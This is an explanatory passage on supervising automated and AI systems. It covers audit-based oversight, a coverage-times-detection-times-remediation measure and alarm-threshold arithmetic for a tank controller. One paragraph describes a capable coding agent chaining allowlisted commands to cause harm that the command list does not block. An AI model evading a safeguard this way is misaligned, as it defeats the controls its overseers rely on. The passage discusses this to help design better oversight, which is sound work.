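Auditing results can replace following each decision if people can see the harm and undo it before it becomes serious. Banks sometimes discover fraud only after a payment has gone through, but they can still protect the customer if they reverse it in time. Manheim and Homewood use this as an example of oversight that corrects failures at an acceptable cost. Nobody can reverse a flood that way, so a tank in a building needs measures to prevent one.

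They suggest a rough measure of how well an organisation deals with failures:

coverage × detection × remediation

Suppose an organisation's audits cover 90% of failures and detect 80% of those, and people can repair 70% of the failures detected. About half of all failures then go unrepaired (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5 are repaired), even though each rate seems high on its own.

Detecting failures is often the hardest part. An overflow is obvious, but a controller that wears out the pump by switching it on and off too often may look perfect in a record of water levels. A further review can catch many of the failures that tired or careless reviewers miss, but Manheim and Homewood point out that more review does not help if the reviewers do not understand the system well enough to recognise the failure.

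Results can also hide errors. A predictive policing program may send more officers to a district, where they record more crimes because more officers are there to see them. The records then seem to confirm the program's prediction.

To act in time, the supervisor has to set the limits early enough. Suppose that the tank's outlet starts to draw in air when the level falls to 30 centimetres, that the level can fall by 1 centimetre per minute, and that a person needs 15 minutes to respond. The alarm must then sound at

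30 + 1 × 15 = 45 centimetres

An alarm at 40 centimetres would leave the supervisor only ten minutes. But with the alarm at 45, the supervisor is called when the controller stops the pump at that level, and again has to decide whether to overrule the controller without knowing its reasons. If the process changes quickly relative to how fast supervisors can respond, they will still have to make many of the decisions themselves when the limits are safe.

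The calculation also depends on the supervisor's model of the tank. If a burst pipe makes the level fall by 3 centimetres per minute, an alarm at 45 centimetres leaves five minutes instead of 15. The limit was right for the expected rate, and the supervisor could not have found the mistake in the records before the pipe burst.

Besides a model of the process, the organisation needs an accurate model of what the AI can do. Carlucci and colleagues identify the hazard that safeguards may not match an AI's actual abilities. For example, a company might let a coding agent run any command on an approved list without asking. This is reasonable if the agent cannot combine approved commands to do something harmful. A more capable agent might find such a combination, and the list would not stop it.

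A change in how people use a system can invalidate the limits too. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes a passenger can take over in heavy rain. The plan fails if the car carries only children, even though the software is the same. Manheim and Homewood are hopeful about supervising limited, well-understood systems this way, but caution against relying on such supervision for future autonomous systems whose risks nobody has identified.
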